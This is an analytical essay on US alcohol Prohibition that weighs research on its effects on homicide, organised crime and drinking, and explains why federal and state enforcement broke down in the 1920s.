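A bootlegger who received watered whiskey could not sue, and one who lost a truckload to hijackers could not report it. Owens (2014) describes the same problem in the drug trade in *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market*: a customer can call the police if a mechanic steals his car, but a heroin buyer cannot take his dealer to small-claims court. Bootleggers therefore relied on force, or a reputation for using it, to enforce their agreements. Force could also win them territory, and a dealer with no nearby rivals could charge more. A man who already faced prison for selling liquor also had less to lose by committing another crime.

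A ban also removes some causes of violence. Drunken people get into fights and attack their families, so if a ban reduces drinking it should reduce those killings. Closing saloons may help too, by ending the crowds in which many brawls began. Livingston, in a draft of *Murder and the Black Market*, puts the two effects in a simple form:

killings = size of the market × (killings by drinkers per unit sold + killings by sellers per unit sold)

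A ban should shrink the first term and enlarge the last, so in theory the total could rise or fall. Not every ban produces armed dealers. *Drug Prohibition and Violence* points out that minimum-wage laws also forbid a kind of transaction, and that the state liquor bans before 1920 seem to have caused little violence.

### The evidence on homicide

Published federal figures show 4.6 homicides per 100,000 people in 1910, 6.8 in 1920 and 9.7 in 1933, the year of repeal. The rate then fell to 6.3 by 1940. It had already risen by almost half in the ten years before the ban, and for most of the period the figures did not cover the whole country, so they do not prove that Prohibition caused a wave of murder, though many writers have taken them as proof. Only ten states reported deaths to the Census Bureau in 1900, and others joined almost every year until the count was complete in 1933.

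States that began reporting late distort the trend because many of them were more violent. Suppose one half of a country always has 4 homicides per 100,000 people and the other half always has 10, so the true national rate is 7. If only the less violent half reports at first, the official rate starts at 4 and jumps to 7 when the other half joins, though neither half has become more violent. Something similar happened in the United States, where states that began reporting shortly before 1920 had especially high murder rates.

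The sociologist Douglas Eckberg tried to correct the series by using regression to estimate what the missing states would have reported (Eckberg 1995, *Using Econometric Forecasting To Correct for Missing Data*). His corrected series lacks most of the apparent rise between 1900 and 1933 and shows no dramatic crime wave, although a national average could still hide a rise in the cities where bootleggers fought.

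Aaron and Musto reached a similar view in 1981, before Eckberg's correction. They found no convincing evidence of a crime wave and noted that homicide rose fastest between 1900 and 1910. Their conclusion has held up better than that argument for it. The early rise in recorded homicides came largely from states joining the count and from doctors failing to record homicides before 1907, so it is not a sound basis for judging the 1920s.

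Emily Owens, who studies the economics of crime, avoided the problem by following each state separately. Her study, published in 2011 as *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, compares murder rates before and after a state banned liquor with changes over the same years in states whose laws stayed the same. Her 2009 draft covers 1900 to 1936 and gives the results step by step:

| What the comparison allows for | Estimated change in the murder rate under a ban |
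|---|---|
| Nothing else | +41% |
| Permanent differences between states | +22% |
| The growth of cities as well | +8% |
| Education, race, immigration and age as well | +7% |
| Changes common to all states in a given year as well | +1% |

The margin of error on the last estimate runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 11%. Dry states had more murders mainly because they differed from other states in other ways and because their towns were growing. Owens concluded that banning liquor did not, on average, raise the murder rate.

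Owens's result is limited evidence about the 1920s because every state was dry from 1920 to 1933, which left no wet states for comparison. When she controls for changes common to all states in each year, she also removes any effect the national ban had on all of them. Her estimate therefore depends on states that went dry before 1920 and on a few that stayed dry after 1933. Many of the early state laws were mild, and residents who could order whiskey by mail had little need for bootleggers.

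Owens also found that support for the wet side was associated with more homicide in dry states. This is weak evidence that bans caused more violence where fewer people accepted them and so more customers kept buying. In her draft, the association appears only under the milder laws, not under outright bans.

In 2014 she tried another approach, based on victims' ages. Modern FBI records show that people killed in black-market violence are 60% more likely to be in their twenties than other homicide victims. Those who die in fights or at the hands of relatives are more often under 20 or over 30. Owens then examined death records from 1900 to 1940. When a state went dry, the homicide rate for people in their twenties rose by as much as 18% relative to the rates for younger and older people. The gap was widest in northern, urban states with many immigrants, and it closed after repeal. One would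 expect this if dealers killed more people while drunks killed fewer, which would also explain why the total barely changed. The method assumes that victims' ages in the 1920s depended on motive in the same way as they have since 1974, which nobody can check directly.

Cities allow a better comparison than states in one respect, because most large cities stayed wet until a legislature or Congress forced them to change, while many counties had been dry for years before their state was. Livingston (2016), in *Murder and the black market*, used city figures from 1911 to 1929 and found that homicides fell as soon as a state began to enforce its ban, but that after three years the effect was too small to measure. One possible explanation is that drinkers lost their saloons at once, while dealers needed time to build a trade and start fighting over it.

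Livingston's earlier draft covers 64 of the 68 largest cities and uses arrests for drunkenness as a rough measure of how much people drank. It finds about 50% more homicides for each such arrest under a ban than in a legal market. At that ratio, a city's homicide rate would fall under a ban only if its drunkenness arrests dropped by more than a third. Boston's dropped by 41% between 1914 and 1925, and its homicide rate fell from 3.8 to 3.3 per 100,000. In Chicago, arrests rose by 37% and the homicide rate rose from 10 to 15.1. Both cities fit the model, but arrests also depend on how police behave, and a police force that took bribes from bootleggers might have changed its habits in other ways.

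Other researchers find that bans did raise homicide. *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (Miron 1999) reports that the national homicide rate rose when the government enforced alcohol and drug bans more heavily, but it uses the uncorrected early figures. *Prohibition, Alcohol, and Murder* (Jensen 2000) found that Prohibition prevented some murders by reducing drinking, but that the ban and its enforcement still raised the homicide rate overall. *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails* compares South Carolina counties under the state liquor monopoly of the 1890s and finds that homicide rose by 30% to 60% in counties that enforced the law more vigorously. García-Jimeno estimates that enforcement during Prohibition raised homicide by about 15%.

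Several of these studies measure enforcement while Owens measures the law, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A ban that officials mostly ignore gives dealers little reason to arm themselves. When police raid more often, they raise the price of the liquor that still gets through and remove dealers, whose territory others then fight over. Good evidence shows that an illegal liquor market had more violence per sale than a legal one. It does not show that the national ban increased total murders, and the enormous rise in the uncorrected figures is mostly a counting error.

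### Did Prohibition create organised crime?

Gangs existed in the large cities well before 1920. They made their money from gambling, prostitution and protection, often with the help of local politicians. In Chicago, James Colosimo had built a brothel business before the ban, and his associate Johnny Torrio moved it into beer. Torrio's lieutenant, Al Capone, later took it over. Aaron and Musto conclude that the rackets were already firmly established when they expanded to take advantage of a new opportunity.

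That expansion still mattered because it favoured gangs that could organise on a larger scale. A liquor business needed breweries, trucks, warehouses and suppliers in other cities, whereas a brothel served one neighbourhood. Liquor also brought the gangs customers who would never have visited a brothel and who did not think of buying a drink as supporting crime. It is hard to say how much Prohibition enlarged the gangs, because illegal firms left few accounts and nobody can observe how the gangs would have grown without it.

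Chicago's killings have received the closest study. Binder and Eghigian (2013), in *Gangland Killings in Chicago, 1919-1933*, examined 729 deaths in Cook County that the Chicago Crime Commission had classed as gangland-style murders. They tied only 40% to bootlegging and found that 43% had nothing to do with organised crime. That is about 290 bootlegging deaths in fifteen years, or 19 a year. The Northern Advocate's *Homicide Ratio* (1929) reported 498 homicides in Chicago in one year, and 19 deaths would have been about 4% of that total.

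Even that number depends on who recorded the motive. Northwestern University's *Homicides Involving Illegal Liquor or Prohibition* lists just 19 cases in which the city's police ledgers mention illegal liquor or the ban. Police often had no witness willing to explain a shooting, so the ledgers must miss many cases, while the Crime Commission counted many killings as gangland killings that were not. The link between liquor and murder looks weaker still in New York, which had its own bootleggers and gangs but a homicide rate of 6.7 per 100,000 in the 1929 report, less than half of Chicago's 15.5.

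## How far drinking fell

Before 1920, tax records showed fairly well how much alcohol Americans drank. Prohibition ended most legal sales, so every figure for the years up to 1933 is an estimate. Researchers have mostly inferred how much people drank from the harms that officials still counted, such as deaths from liver disease and arrests for drunkenness.

In *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932), Warburton made three separate estimates of drinking, based on alcohol production from each source of supply, death rates, and drunkenness arrests. Using three methods was sensible because each is prone to different errors. Production estimates miss hidden stills, but death records include deaths from drink regardless of where the liquor came from.

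Thornton (1991), in a paper for the Cato Institute, reports that Warburton found a fall of perhaps 20% in the alcohol Americans bought between 1911–14 and 1927–30. That figure is probably for the total quantity. The population grew by about a quarter between those periods, so consumption per head would have fallen to 0.80 ÷ 1.25, or 64% of its earlier level. Warburton's estimates for each drink, a 70% fall in beer and rises of 10% in spirits and 65% in wine, give nearly the same result. In 1915, beer supplied 63% of the alcohol Americans drank, spirits 33% and wine 4%, so these changes would bring the total to about 62% of its earlier level. Warburton's work therefore suggests that the average person drank a little over a third less in the late 1920s than before the war, although he thought he might have underestimated spirits.

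### From deaths and arrests to gallons

Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from four series: deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. A researcher can measure how closely each series follows drinking in years with legal sales, then use the deaths or arrests of the 1920s to estimate consumption, assuming the same relationship held under the ban.

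A later study of cirrhosis supplies numbers for an example. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared American death rates with alcohol consumption in 1900–19 and 1935–50 and found roughly this relationship:

cirrhosis deaths per 100,000 people = 0.9 + 1.85 × litres of pure alcohol per person

Around 1910, cirrhosis killed roughly 13 people per 100,000, which implies drinking of (13 − 0.9) ÷ 1.85, or about 6.5 litres a head. During Prohibition the death rate averaged 7.3, which implies about 3.5 litres. By this calculation, drinking fell by nearly half.

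The calculation depends on the equation, and Dills and Miron warn that the link between drinking and cirrhosis deaths is far from exact. When they ran the same comparison for other countries after the Second World War, an extra litre of alcohol was associated with 2.8 more deaths per 100,000 in Sweden but only 0.2 in Ireland. Deaths can also lag behind changes in drinking. They may fall soon after consumption does, because a damaged liver can partly recover when someone stops drinking, but a new drinker may take decades to die of the disease.

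Miron and Zwiebel concluded that drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of the ban, recovered to 60–70% over the next several years, and was still at about that level just after repeal. The table compares their estimate with some of the raw figures, with each series set to 100 before the ban. The alcoholism deaths come from a table in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, and the psychosis rates from Aaron and Musto.

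| Measure | Before the ban | Early in the ban | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol per head (Miron and Zwiebel) | 100 | about 30 | 60–70 |
| Deaths from alcoholism | 100 (1910–16) | 19 (1920) | 73 (1925–29) |
| Alcoholic psychosis, New York | 100 (1910) | 26 (1920) | 57 (1931) |
| Alcoholic psychosis, Massachusetts | 100 (1910) | 44 (1922) | 53 (1929) |

All four rows show a steep fall and then a partial rebound. Cirrhosis rebounded less, as expected given its slow response to changes in drinking. Aaron and Musto give a cirrhosis death rate among men of 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 and 10.7 in 1929. They also cite Gusfield, who reviewed Warburton's estimates and a 1948 revision of them, and put the fall in total drinking at between a third and a half.

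These measures mostly track heavy drinkers. The true fall was larger than the table suggests if people who used to have a beer with dinner gave it up more readily than alcoholics gave up whiskey, and smaller if they gave it up less readily. Some of the deaths that doctors attributed to alcoholism in the 1920s were also probably due to wood alcohol in poisoned liquor, which would make the recovery in drinking look stronger than it was.

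Thornton argues that drinking would probably have passed its old level in the mid-1930s even without repeal. He extends Warburton's growth rates for 1921 to 1929, when spirits consumption per head rose by 520% and beer by 463%. But consumption in 1921 was close to its lowest point, when bootleggers were only getting organised, so growth from there was bound to look large. Deaths from alcoholism stayed at about 4 per 100,000 from 1926 to 1929, and Warburton's own estimates level off towards the end of the decade. Thornton also writes that the death rate from alcoholism returned to its level before the First World War, but in the Schaffer table the highest rate of the 1920s was 4.0, against an average of 5.2 in 1910–16.

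### Whether drinking was already falling

Opponents of the ban said that Americans had been growing more sober for decades until Prohibition interrupted them. Thornton likewise writes that consumption per head had been falling steadily before the ban, and he dates the decline from 1910. Aaron and Musto say it was rising. They cite government figures for average yearly consumption per head:

| Period | Spirits (proof gallons) | Beer (gallons) |
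|---|---|---|
| 1900–04 | 1.36 | 16.94 |
| 1910–14 | 1.46 | 20.38 |

A proof gallon is half alcohol. If beer was about 4.5% alcohol, the two drinks together supplied 1.44 gallons of pure alcohol per person in the first period and 1.65 in the second, a rise of about 14%. Aaron and Musto are therefore right about the first decade of the century. The years after 1910 are less clear, but Dills and Miron found no sign of a decline in the consumption figures until 1918, so any fall between 1910 and 1917 must have been small.

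Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up different measures. Thornton says that Americans were spending a shrinking share of their income on alcohol, but that can happen even while people drink more, if their incomes grow faster than their spending on it. Cirrhosis deaths began to fall in 1908, but consumption had not fallen, so something else must have lowered them at first. There is little support for a long trend towards sobriety, but the sharp drop in drinking in 1918 and 1919 is well established and came before the Eighteenth Amendment took effect.

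### How much of the fall the ban caused

Deaths from alcoholism fell from 5.2 per 100,000 in 1917 to 2.7 in 1918, 1.6 in 1919 and 1.0 in 1920, the first year of national Prohibition. More than four-fifths of that drop happened before 1920. Cirrhosis had also almost reached its 1920 level by 1919.

State bans don't explain the fall in cirrhosis well. Thirty-one states were dry by 1918, but they were mostly rural, and 52% of Americans still lived in wet ones. Dills and Miron found that cirrhosis fell most steeply in states that had stayed wet, including New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

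Federal wartime measures are a more plausible explanation for the fall. Congress halted the distilling of spirits in 1917, and the tax on a gallon of spirits rose from $1.10 to $3.20 that October and $6.40 in February 1919. Breweries closed in the autumn of 1918, and a wartime ban on sales began in July 1919. Dills and Miron doubt that these policies explain most of the fall, partly because Congress provided no money to enforce them. They point instead to the collapse in immigration and to the influenza epidemic of 1918, which may have killed many people who would otherwise have died of drink, but they admit that they cannot rule the policies out.

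In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) tried to allow for other causes and concluded that the ban had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on drinking, meaning that it may have increased it. His 1991 paper with Zwiebel compares drinking under the ban with drinking before it, while the 1999 paper compares it with what people would have drunk in the same years without a ban, so the later finding does not reverse the earlier one. For example, if drinking stood at 100 before the war and 65 in 1925, it fell by 35%. If it would have been 75 in 1925 without the ban, the ban reduced it by only 13%. If it would have been 60, the ban increased drinking despite the overall fall.

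Nobody can observe drinking in an America without Prohibition, so estimates of the ban's effect depend on the method used. Dills and Miron assumed that each year's cirrhosis rate depends on the previous year's. In their estimates for the whole century, nearly 90% of any change carries over to the next year. If a war pushes the rate down, more than half of the drop remains five years later, and they do not attribute that part to the ban. They also controlled for taxes, income, the age of the population and Britain's cirrhosis rate, as a stand-in for changing attitudes to drink. Their estimates of the ban's effect ranged from an increase of about 21% to a reduction of about 31%, with an average reduction of 12.6%. They settled on a reduction of 10–20%.

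Britain's rate is a risky measure of attitudes because Britain restricted drinking too. It cut pub hours and raised liquor taxes during the war, and kept much of both measures afterwards. Thornton notes that deaths from drink also fell in Britain, Ireland and Denmark during the war and continued to fall in the 1920s without prohibition. This is good evidence that a country could reduce drinking without a ban, but weaker evidence that American drinking would have stayed low if the wartime limits had lapsed.

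Arrests offer a check on cirrhosis because a drinker can get arrested the same night. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, a 2005 article by Dills, Jacobson and Miron with the same title as Miron's paper, used two surveys of police departments. The World League Against Alcoholism, which supported Prohibition, had collected figures from up to 301 cities for 1910–23. The Moderation League, which opposed it, had collected figures from up to 599 cities for 1914–25. The two surveys mostly agree, which is reassuring because their sponsors wanted opposite answers. Arrests fell every year from 1913 to 1920, rose from 1921, and levelled off from 1923 at 36–52% below their average before 1918.

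After allowing for other influences, Dills and colleagues estimate that the ban cut arrests by 20–30% in 1920–22 and had almost no effect in 1923–25. The second result deserves less confidence than the first. One of the surveys provides 6,235 observations, but national influences such as income and the liquor tax have the same value for every city in a given year, so the model has to estimate six national effects from only twelve yearly values of each. Some of the results are hard to believe, such as the finding that a rise of one percentage point in the share of people aged 15 to 24 is associated with at least 40% more arrests. The model also attributes part of the fall to the federal tax on spirits, which bootleggers rarely paid.

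Police behaviour adds to the uncertainty. If officers became stricter with drunks, drinking would look higher than it was, but officers who wanted Prohibition to look successful might have arrested fewer of them. Some may have charged drunks with liquor offences instead of drunkenness. The economist Irving Fisher, the best-known academic supporter of the ban, claimed that people were drinking less but getting drunker because bootleg liquor was so strong and impure.

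The evidence that drinking fell from its pre-war level is much stronger than the evidence for how much of the fall the ban caused. Wartime measures probably caused much of the early drop, and the ban then slowed the recovery, though by how much after 1922 is uncertain.

### Infant deaths after repeal

Repeal provides another test of whether the ban still restrained drinkers by 1933. If it did not, the return of legal sales should have had little effect on their health. After repeal, communities could decide whether to allow sales, so wet and dry counties existed side by side.

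Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), in *Legalise it*, compared infant mortality from 1933 to 1939 in three groups of counties: wet counties, which allowed alcohol sales, dry counties with at least one wet neighbour, and dry counties surrounded by other dry counties. Infant deaths rose by similar amounts in the first two groups, relative to the third, probably because people in dry counties with a wet neighbour drove across the border to buy alcohol. They attribute 4,493 extra infant deaths a year to repeal. They have some evidence that problem drinkers drank more during pregnancy, but do not rule out other causes.

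This result suggests that the ban still had some effect in its later years. It is not conclusive, because counties chose whether to allow alcohol sales, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affected infant health. Repeal may also have improved health in some respects. In a separate study of cities, the same economists linked legal sales to 3,418 fewer deaths a year, mostly from accidents, a category that includes poisoning.

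Jacks and colleagues also report that consumption per head fell by 63% between 1910 and 1934. That figure overstates the fall in drinking because it comes from legal sales, and in 1934 many people were still buying from bootleggers.

### Who drank less

Aaron and Musto report that observers then and since agree that drinking fell most among workers, by an estimated 50% or so. They think the main reason was price. The average family earned $2,600 in 1928, or $50 a week. The table gives the price of a quart that year and its cost as a share of a week's income. The last column adjusts for the general rise in prices, which Dills and Miron put at about 75%.

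| Drink | Price per quart, 1928 | Share of weekly income | Compared with 1916 | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | $0.80 | 1.6% | 6 times | 3.4 times |
| Gin | $5.90 | 11.8% | 5 times | 2.9 times |
| Whiskey | $7.00 | 14.0% | 4 times | 2.3 times |

A quart of beer a day would have cost $5.60 a week, or 11% of the average family's income, and many workers earned less than average. Beer's price also rose more than that of any other drink. A wealthier drinker could afford the new prices and might have had a cellar full of liquor bought before 1920. One Methodist minister complained in 1923 that the lawbreakers were mostly the rich, "who seem to think it smart".

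Alcohol prices during Prohibition are uncertain. Warburton collected a very wide range of prices, and Dills and Miron point out that some drinks cost less than before the ban, even before adjusting for inflation. Buyers had good reason to look for the cheapest seller and stock up. Dills and Miron would have expected cirrhosis to almost disappear if the average price had risen as much as the usual figures suggest. They suggest that heavy drinkers may have kept buying at almost any price, or that prices rose less than people thought because bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations. Miron also considers a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which the ban made drinking more attractive.

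The first explanation fits the class difference fairly well. A price rise would have cut the beer drinking of a worker on a tight budget much more than the whiskey drinking of an alcoholic or a banker. Since cirrhosis rates mostly reflect how much the heaviest drinkers drank, they could easily miss much of the change among workers.

### Widespread evasion and less drinking

Stories of evasion are compatible with a large fall in drinking. Suppose a saloon legally sold 100 drinks a night in 1915, and a speakeasy on the same street sold 50 in 1927. Illegal sales would have risen from zero to 50 a night, while drinking halved. Whether that is a failure or a success depends on whether one counts illegal sales or total drinks.

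The number of illegal bars is a misleading measure of how much people drank. Thornton cites a New Jersey businessman who claimed there were ten times as many places to get a drink as before the ban, and a count in Rochester, New York, that found twice as many speakeasies as saloons that had closed. But speakeasies were usually small because they had to stay hidden, so twice as many bars could still have sold less alcohol.

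Evasion alone is therefore weak evidence that Prohibition failed, since a law can change behaviour without winning acceptance. In the model of lawbreaking used earlier, acceptance raises m, a person's own unwillingness to break the rule, while higher prices lower b, what the buyer gains from breaking it. Sellers charged more to make up for the penalties they risked, so a worker who thought the ban was an insult might still buy less beer at 80 cents a quart. The fall in drinking does not show how many Americans had come to think the law was right.

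## Why enforcement broke down, 1920–1930

The Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban but did not specify how they should divide the work. Aaron and Musto report that the dispute over those words lasted throughout Prohibition. García-Jimeno, drawing on Kyvig, explains that Congress set up only a modest federal force because it expected state and local police to help and most citizens to obey.

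In 1919 the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, whose Treasury bureau was about to take over enforcement, warned that no law could work "except with the assistance and cooperation of the law-abiding element". He appealed to police, churches, charities and even people who had opposed the amendment, but got very little help, according to the Wickersham Commission's *History of Prohibition Enforcement Before the Bureau of Prohibition Act 1927*, a chapter of its 1931 report. Dry organisations largely stopped trying to persuade the public and relied on federal power instead.

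Concurrent power also tempted each government to leave the cost to the other. Suppose a state could close its illegal bars for $1 million a year and valued the result at $1.5 million. It would gain $500,000 by acting if nobody else would. But if there was an even chance that federal agents would do the job anyway, waiting would gain the state $750,000 on average. The commission found that even states with their own long-standing bans increasingly left the work to Washington, sometimes where local feeling strongly favoured the law. Cooperation could therefore fail even if the public accepted the law as much as before.

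### The federal force

The first enforcement agency was the Prohibition Unit, an office within the Bureau of Internal Revenue. The figures below come from the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) by the Wickersham Commission (officially the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement). Each fiscal year ended on June 30. Turnover is the share of enforcement posts in which one person replaced another during the year. The budget column includes a narcotics unit, which received about a tenth of the money, but the other columns exclude it.

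| Fiscal year | Budget | All staff | Enforcement staff | Turnover in enforcement posts | Dismissals for cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | $3.1 million | 2,239 | 1,512 | 16% | 30 |
| 1921 | $7.1 million | 2,285 | 1,372 | 96% | 194 |
| 1923 | $9.3 million | 3,288 | 2,012 | 48% | 197 |
| 1925 | $11.3 million | 3,564 | 2,320 | 24% | 182 |
| 1927 | $13.3 million | 3,981 | 2,577 | 38% | 196 |
| 1930 | $15.0 million | 4,386 | 2,836 | 23% | 85 |

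The 1920 budget is higher than the $2.1 million Congress voted for nationwide enforcement, mainly because it includes $800,000 for the wartime ban. It also covered less than six months of constitutional Prohibition, so 1921 is a fairer starting point. The budget roughly doubled from 1921 to 1930. Customs and the Coast Guard spent additional money catching smugglers.

In June 1920 the Prohibition Unit had about one enforcement officer for every 70,000 Americans. Congress had exempted these jobs from the civil service rules, under which applicants had to pass an examination. According to Aaron and Musto, the Anti-Saloon League lobbied for the exemption so that men of "strong prohibitionist principle" could serve. In practice, politicians used the posts to reward their supporters.

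Most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year in 1920, and by 1930 a new agent started at $2,300. At the 1928 price of $7 a quart, a truckload of 500 gallons of whiskey was worth $14,000. Its owner could offer an agent a year's starting pay to let the truck through and lose only a sixth of the cargo's value.

Many agents took bribes. In 1921 the Prohibition Unit fired 100 New York agents at once for misconduct, and a federal grand jury there declared that almost none of the agents had the intelligence or character for the job. By June 1930 the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for offences such as bribery, theft and perjury, or about one for every eleven appointments. This count includes only those whom superiors caught. Honest officials rarely stayed long enough to become good at the work. Between 1921 and 1925, 184 men held the 48 posts of state director.

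The Treasury and Congress tried to repair the agency three times. In 1925 the Treasury put a retired general, Lincoln Andrews, in charge, and he replaced the state directors with administrators for 24 districts. In 1927 Congress turned the Unit into a separate Bureau of Prohibition and placed its staff under civil service rules. 59% of the serving employees who took the required examination failed. The agency also began training its agents that year, seven years after the ban took effect. In 1930 Congress moved the Bureau to the Justice Department. The Treasury kept the permits for industrial alcohol because its officials were used to relying on taxpayers' voluntary compliance. Crime-fighting had begun to conflict with that approach, according to *Bureau of Prohibition U.S. Department of Justice 1930-1933*, a history by ATF, the modern federal alcohol and firearms agency.

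The later reforms seem to have helped. Dismissals for cause fell from 5.1% of staff in 1928 to 1.9% in 1930, although the drop could also mean that superiors were looking less hard for misconduct.

Cooperation was poor within the federal government too. Customs officers and the Coast Guard had worked together for years, but they had too little respect for the new service to work readily with it, even though all three belonged to the Treasury until 1930. In 1925 Andrews found only 280 men patrolling the land borders with Canada and Mexico. They covered 3,700 miles in three eight-hour shifts, which left one man on duty for every 40 miles. Andrews wanted 1,500 or 1,600 men, but he told senators that even a sealed border would not greatly reduce the supply, because most bootleg liquor came from industrial and medicinal alcohol made inside the country.

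### States and police withdraw

New York passed its own enforcement law, the Mullan-Gage Act, in 1921. It set heavier penalties than the Volstead Act and, according to the Evening Post's *State Prohibition* (1923), let police search and arrest people without a warrant. The legislature repealed it in May 1923. According to American Heritage's *1923 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1998), the repeal moved the main burden of enforcement from 25,000 state and local officers to about 250 federal agents.

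Governor Alfred E. Smith, a Democrat, considered the bill to repeal New York's enforcement law for four weeks before signing it. President Warren Harding had published a letter insisting that states had a duty to enforce the amendment. TIME's *PROHIBITION*, a news report from that year, describes Smith's reply that repeal did not reduce Congress's power and that the Volstead Act still applied in New York. Smith argued that the amendment allowed states to enforce the ban but did not order them to. He also objected that, with both state and federal laws in force, a man could be punished twice for one offence, which the Supreme Court had allowed in 1922. Smith's reading of the amendment was sound. Harding could appeal to the states, but Congress had no power to make a legislature pass a criminal law.

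Smith reminded New York's police that they still had to enforce the federal law, but few people believed they would. State enforcement had already stopped working in much of New York before the repeal. One supporter of repeal claimed that 13,000 indictments under the state law had led to only 18 convictions, though that number may be exaggerated. Manhattan's district attorney said that grand jurors had heard 600 liquor cases in May 1923 and indicted in only 47. Since the legislature voted for repeal on May 4, the jurors may have seen little point in charging people under a law that was about to disappear.

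García-Jimeno thinks the state's large urban population, which had opposed the ban from the start, explains this early repeal better than crime does. Other states followed more slowly. Nevada replaced its law in 1923, but its supreme court struck down the new one because of a fault in the title, and the legislature did not pass another. Montana repealed its law in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts, by referendum, in 1930. Voters in Illinois and Rhode Island also backed repeal that year. Maryland had never passed an enforcement law. Its governor, Albert Ritchie, held that each state should decide the liquor question for itself.

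A state law did not guarantee cooperation either. Only a few states had a separate department to enforce the ban. Elsewhere the job fell to ordinary police and sheriffs, who answered to local voters. García-Jimeno cites a judge in Oklahoma, a dry state, who said that nobody could win election as sheriff there if voters knew he meant to enforce prohibition.

Enforcement varied with local opinion. García-Jimeno, again following Kyvig, reports that people in Idaho, Oregon and Washington had come to accept the ban, while in Louisiana almost all enforcement depended on federal agents. In Boston, Detroit, New York and other big northern cities, most people ignored the law and police did little about it, especially after the middle of the decade. The commission called the result "virtual local option". Voters had used local option to ban alcohol sales before 1920, and now a city's police and officials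 could in effect choose to allow them.

### Juries, crowded courts and bargain days

As states withdrew from enforcement, federal courts took on more of the work. García-Jimeno counted prosecutions in the Attorney General's annual reports. Federal prosecutors started just over 100 Prohibition cases per million people in 1920 and almost 500 per million in 1925, when these cases made up 80% of all federal criminal prosecutions.

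Other figures support the growth in cases. In a population of about 115 million, 500 prosecutions per million is roughly 57,000. The commission reports 37,018 convictions in the year to June 1926, which would fit if about two-thirds of cases ended in conviction. It also says that liquor prosecutions rose sevenfold in the first five years, a steeper rise than García-Jimeno reports. The 80% share is less certain, because liquor offences made up only somewhat more than half of federal arrests by 1930. Arrests and prosecutions are different counts, but the share may have fallen by then, or 80% may be too high.

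Before Prohibition, federal judges had mostly heard a modest number of substantial cases. Now they had to deal with waiters and truck drivers, as a police court would. Jurors were also often lenient. In the early years, agents brought weak cases and made illegal searches, and many jurors distrusted their testimony. Later, juries acquitted well-known nightclub owners in widely reported trials. Congress had given jurors further grounds to acquit by leaving "nonintoxicating" fruit juice undefined, so each jury had to decide whether a household's wine was intoxicating.

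Prosecutors responded with "bargain days", on which defendants pleaded guilty in return for a small fine. This cleared the court's list and avoided the risk of an acquittal. In the year to June 1930, more than eight-ninths of federal liquor convictions came from guilty pleas, according to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement. Across all federal courts, 41.4% of convictions led to prison time, but in three crowded urban districts the shares were 6.3%, 5.0% and 3.9%.

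In the model of lawbreaking used earlier, a bargain day raises p, the chance of punishment, but lowers F, the penalty. Suppose a speakeasy makes a profit of $100 a week, and its barman is caught twice a year and fined $50 each time. The fines total $100, about 2% of the yearly profit of $5,200, so the owner can treat them like a licence fee. The commission thought large bootlegging firms similarly treated their employees' fines as an ordinary business cost.

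Prosecutors had a better tool in the padlock order, which let a judge close a building without a jury conviction. Agents closed many speakeasies this way, but the commission found that suppliers opened new ones just as fast, so the total did not fall. Agents seldom reached the people who financed the trade, but when they did, the cases were large. One conspiracy indictment named 219 people and another named 156.

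The courts did send many people to prison. The number of federal prisoners serving more than a year rose from at most 5,268 in 1921 to 14,115 in 1930. In the five main federal prisons, about a third of long-term inmates were there for liquor offences. A seller's risk depended heavily on where he was caught.

### Who was punished

Prohibition enforcement fell more heavily on drinkers with less money. Police could shut a workers' saloon and stop its beer deliveries more easily than they could keep a banker from drinking at his club. The commission noted that closing a speakeasy was much easier than closing a large hotel whose owners had influence. Home searches, mostly under state laws, also seemed to fall more on people of modest means. Some of this disparity would have occurred even if officials had tried to be fair, because small sellers are easier to catch. But workers resented it when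 employers who drank alcohol themselves praised Prohibition for keeping their employees sober.

Enforcement also varied by race and origin. García-Jimeno reports that, in most of the South, police enforced the ban particularly against Black people. In *The War on Alcohol* (2016), the historian Lisa McGirr argues that police and volunteer enforcers concentrated on Black southerners, Mexican Americans, European immigrants and poor whites, while wealthier drinkers had little to fear. In Williamson County, Illinois, members of the Ku Klux Klan joined raids on the homes of Italian mining families in the winter of 1923–24, and federal officers authorized some of them to do so.

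Much of McGirr's evidence comes from particular places, so it shows that enforcement was unequal better than it shows how widespread the problem was nationally. Unequal enforcement still helps explain why people found Prohibition hard to accept. Tyler found that people obey more readily when authorities treat them neutrally. An Italian miner who watched Klansmen search his kitchen had reason to see the law as an attack on his community, whatever he thought of drink. Unequal enforcement also protected the ban for a time, because the people it hurt most had little political power and those with influence could comfortably ignore the law.

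### Wiretaps and longer sentences

Some supporters of Prohibition wanted the government to enforce it more aggressively. The commission complained that supporters of the ban had publicly approved of lawless raids and even killings by agents, which turned many otherwise law-abiding people against enforcement. According to ATF, Andrews told the Senate that the situation resembled war, with nationwide bootlegging conspiracies, and asked for a much better intelligence service.

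The Supreme Court ruled on wiretapping in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Roy Olmstead, a former police lieutenant, ran a liquor business in Seattle that employed about fifty people. Federal agents tapped telephone lines outside his home and in the basement of his office building, and listened for months without a warrant. The Court upheld the resulting convictions by five votes to four, reasoning that the agents had not entered Olmstead's property or taken any physical thing, so there had been no search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment.

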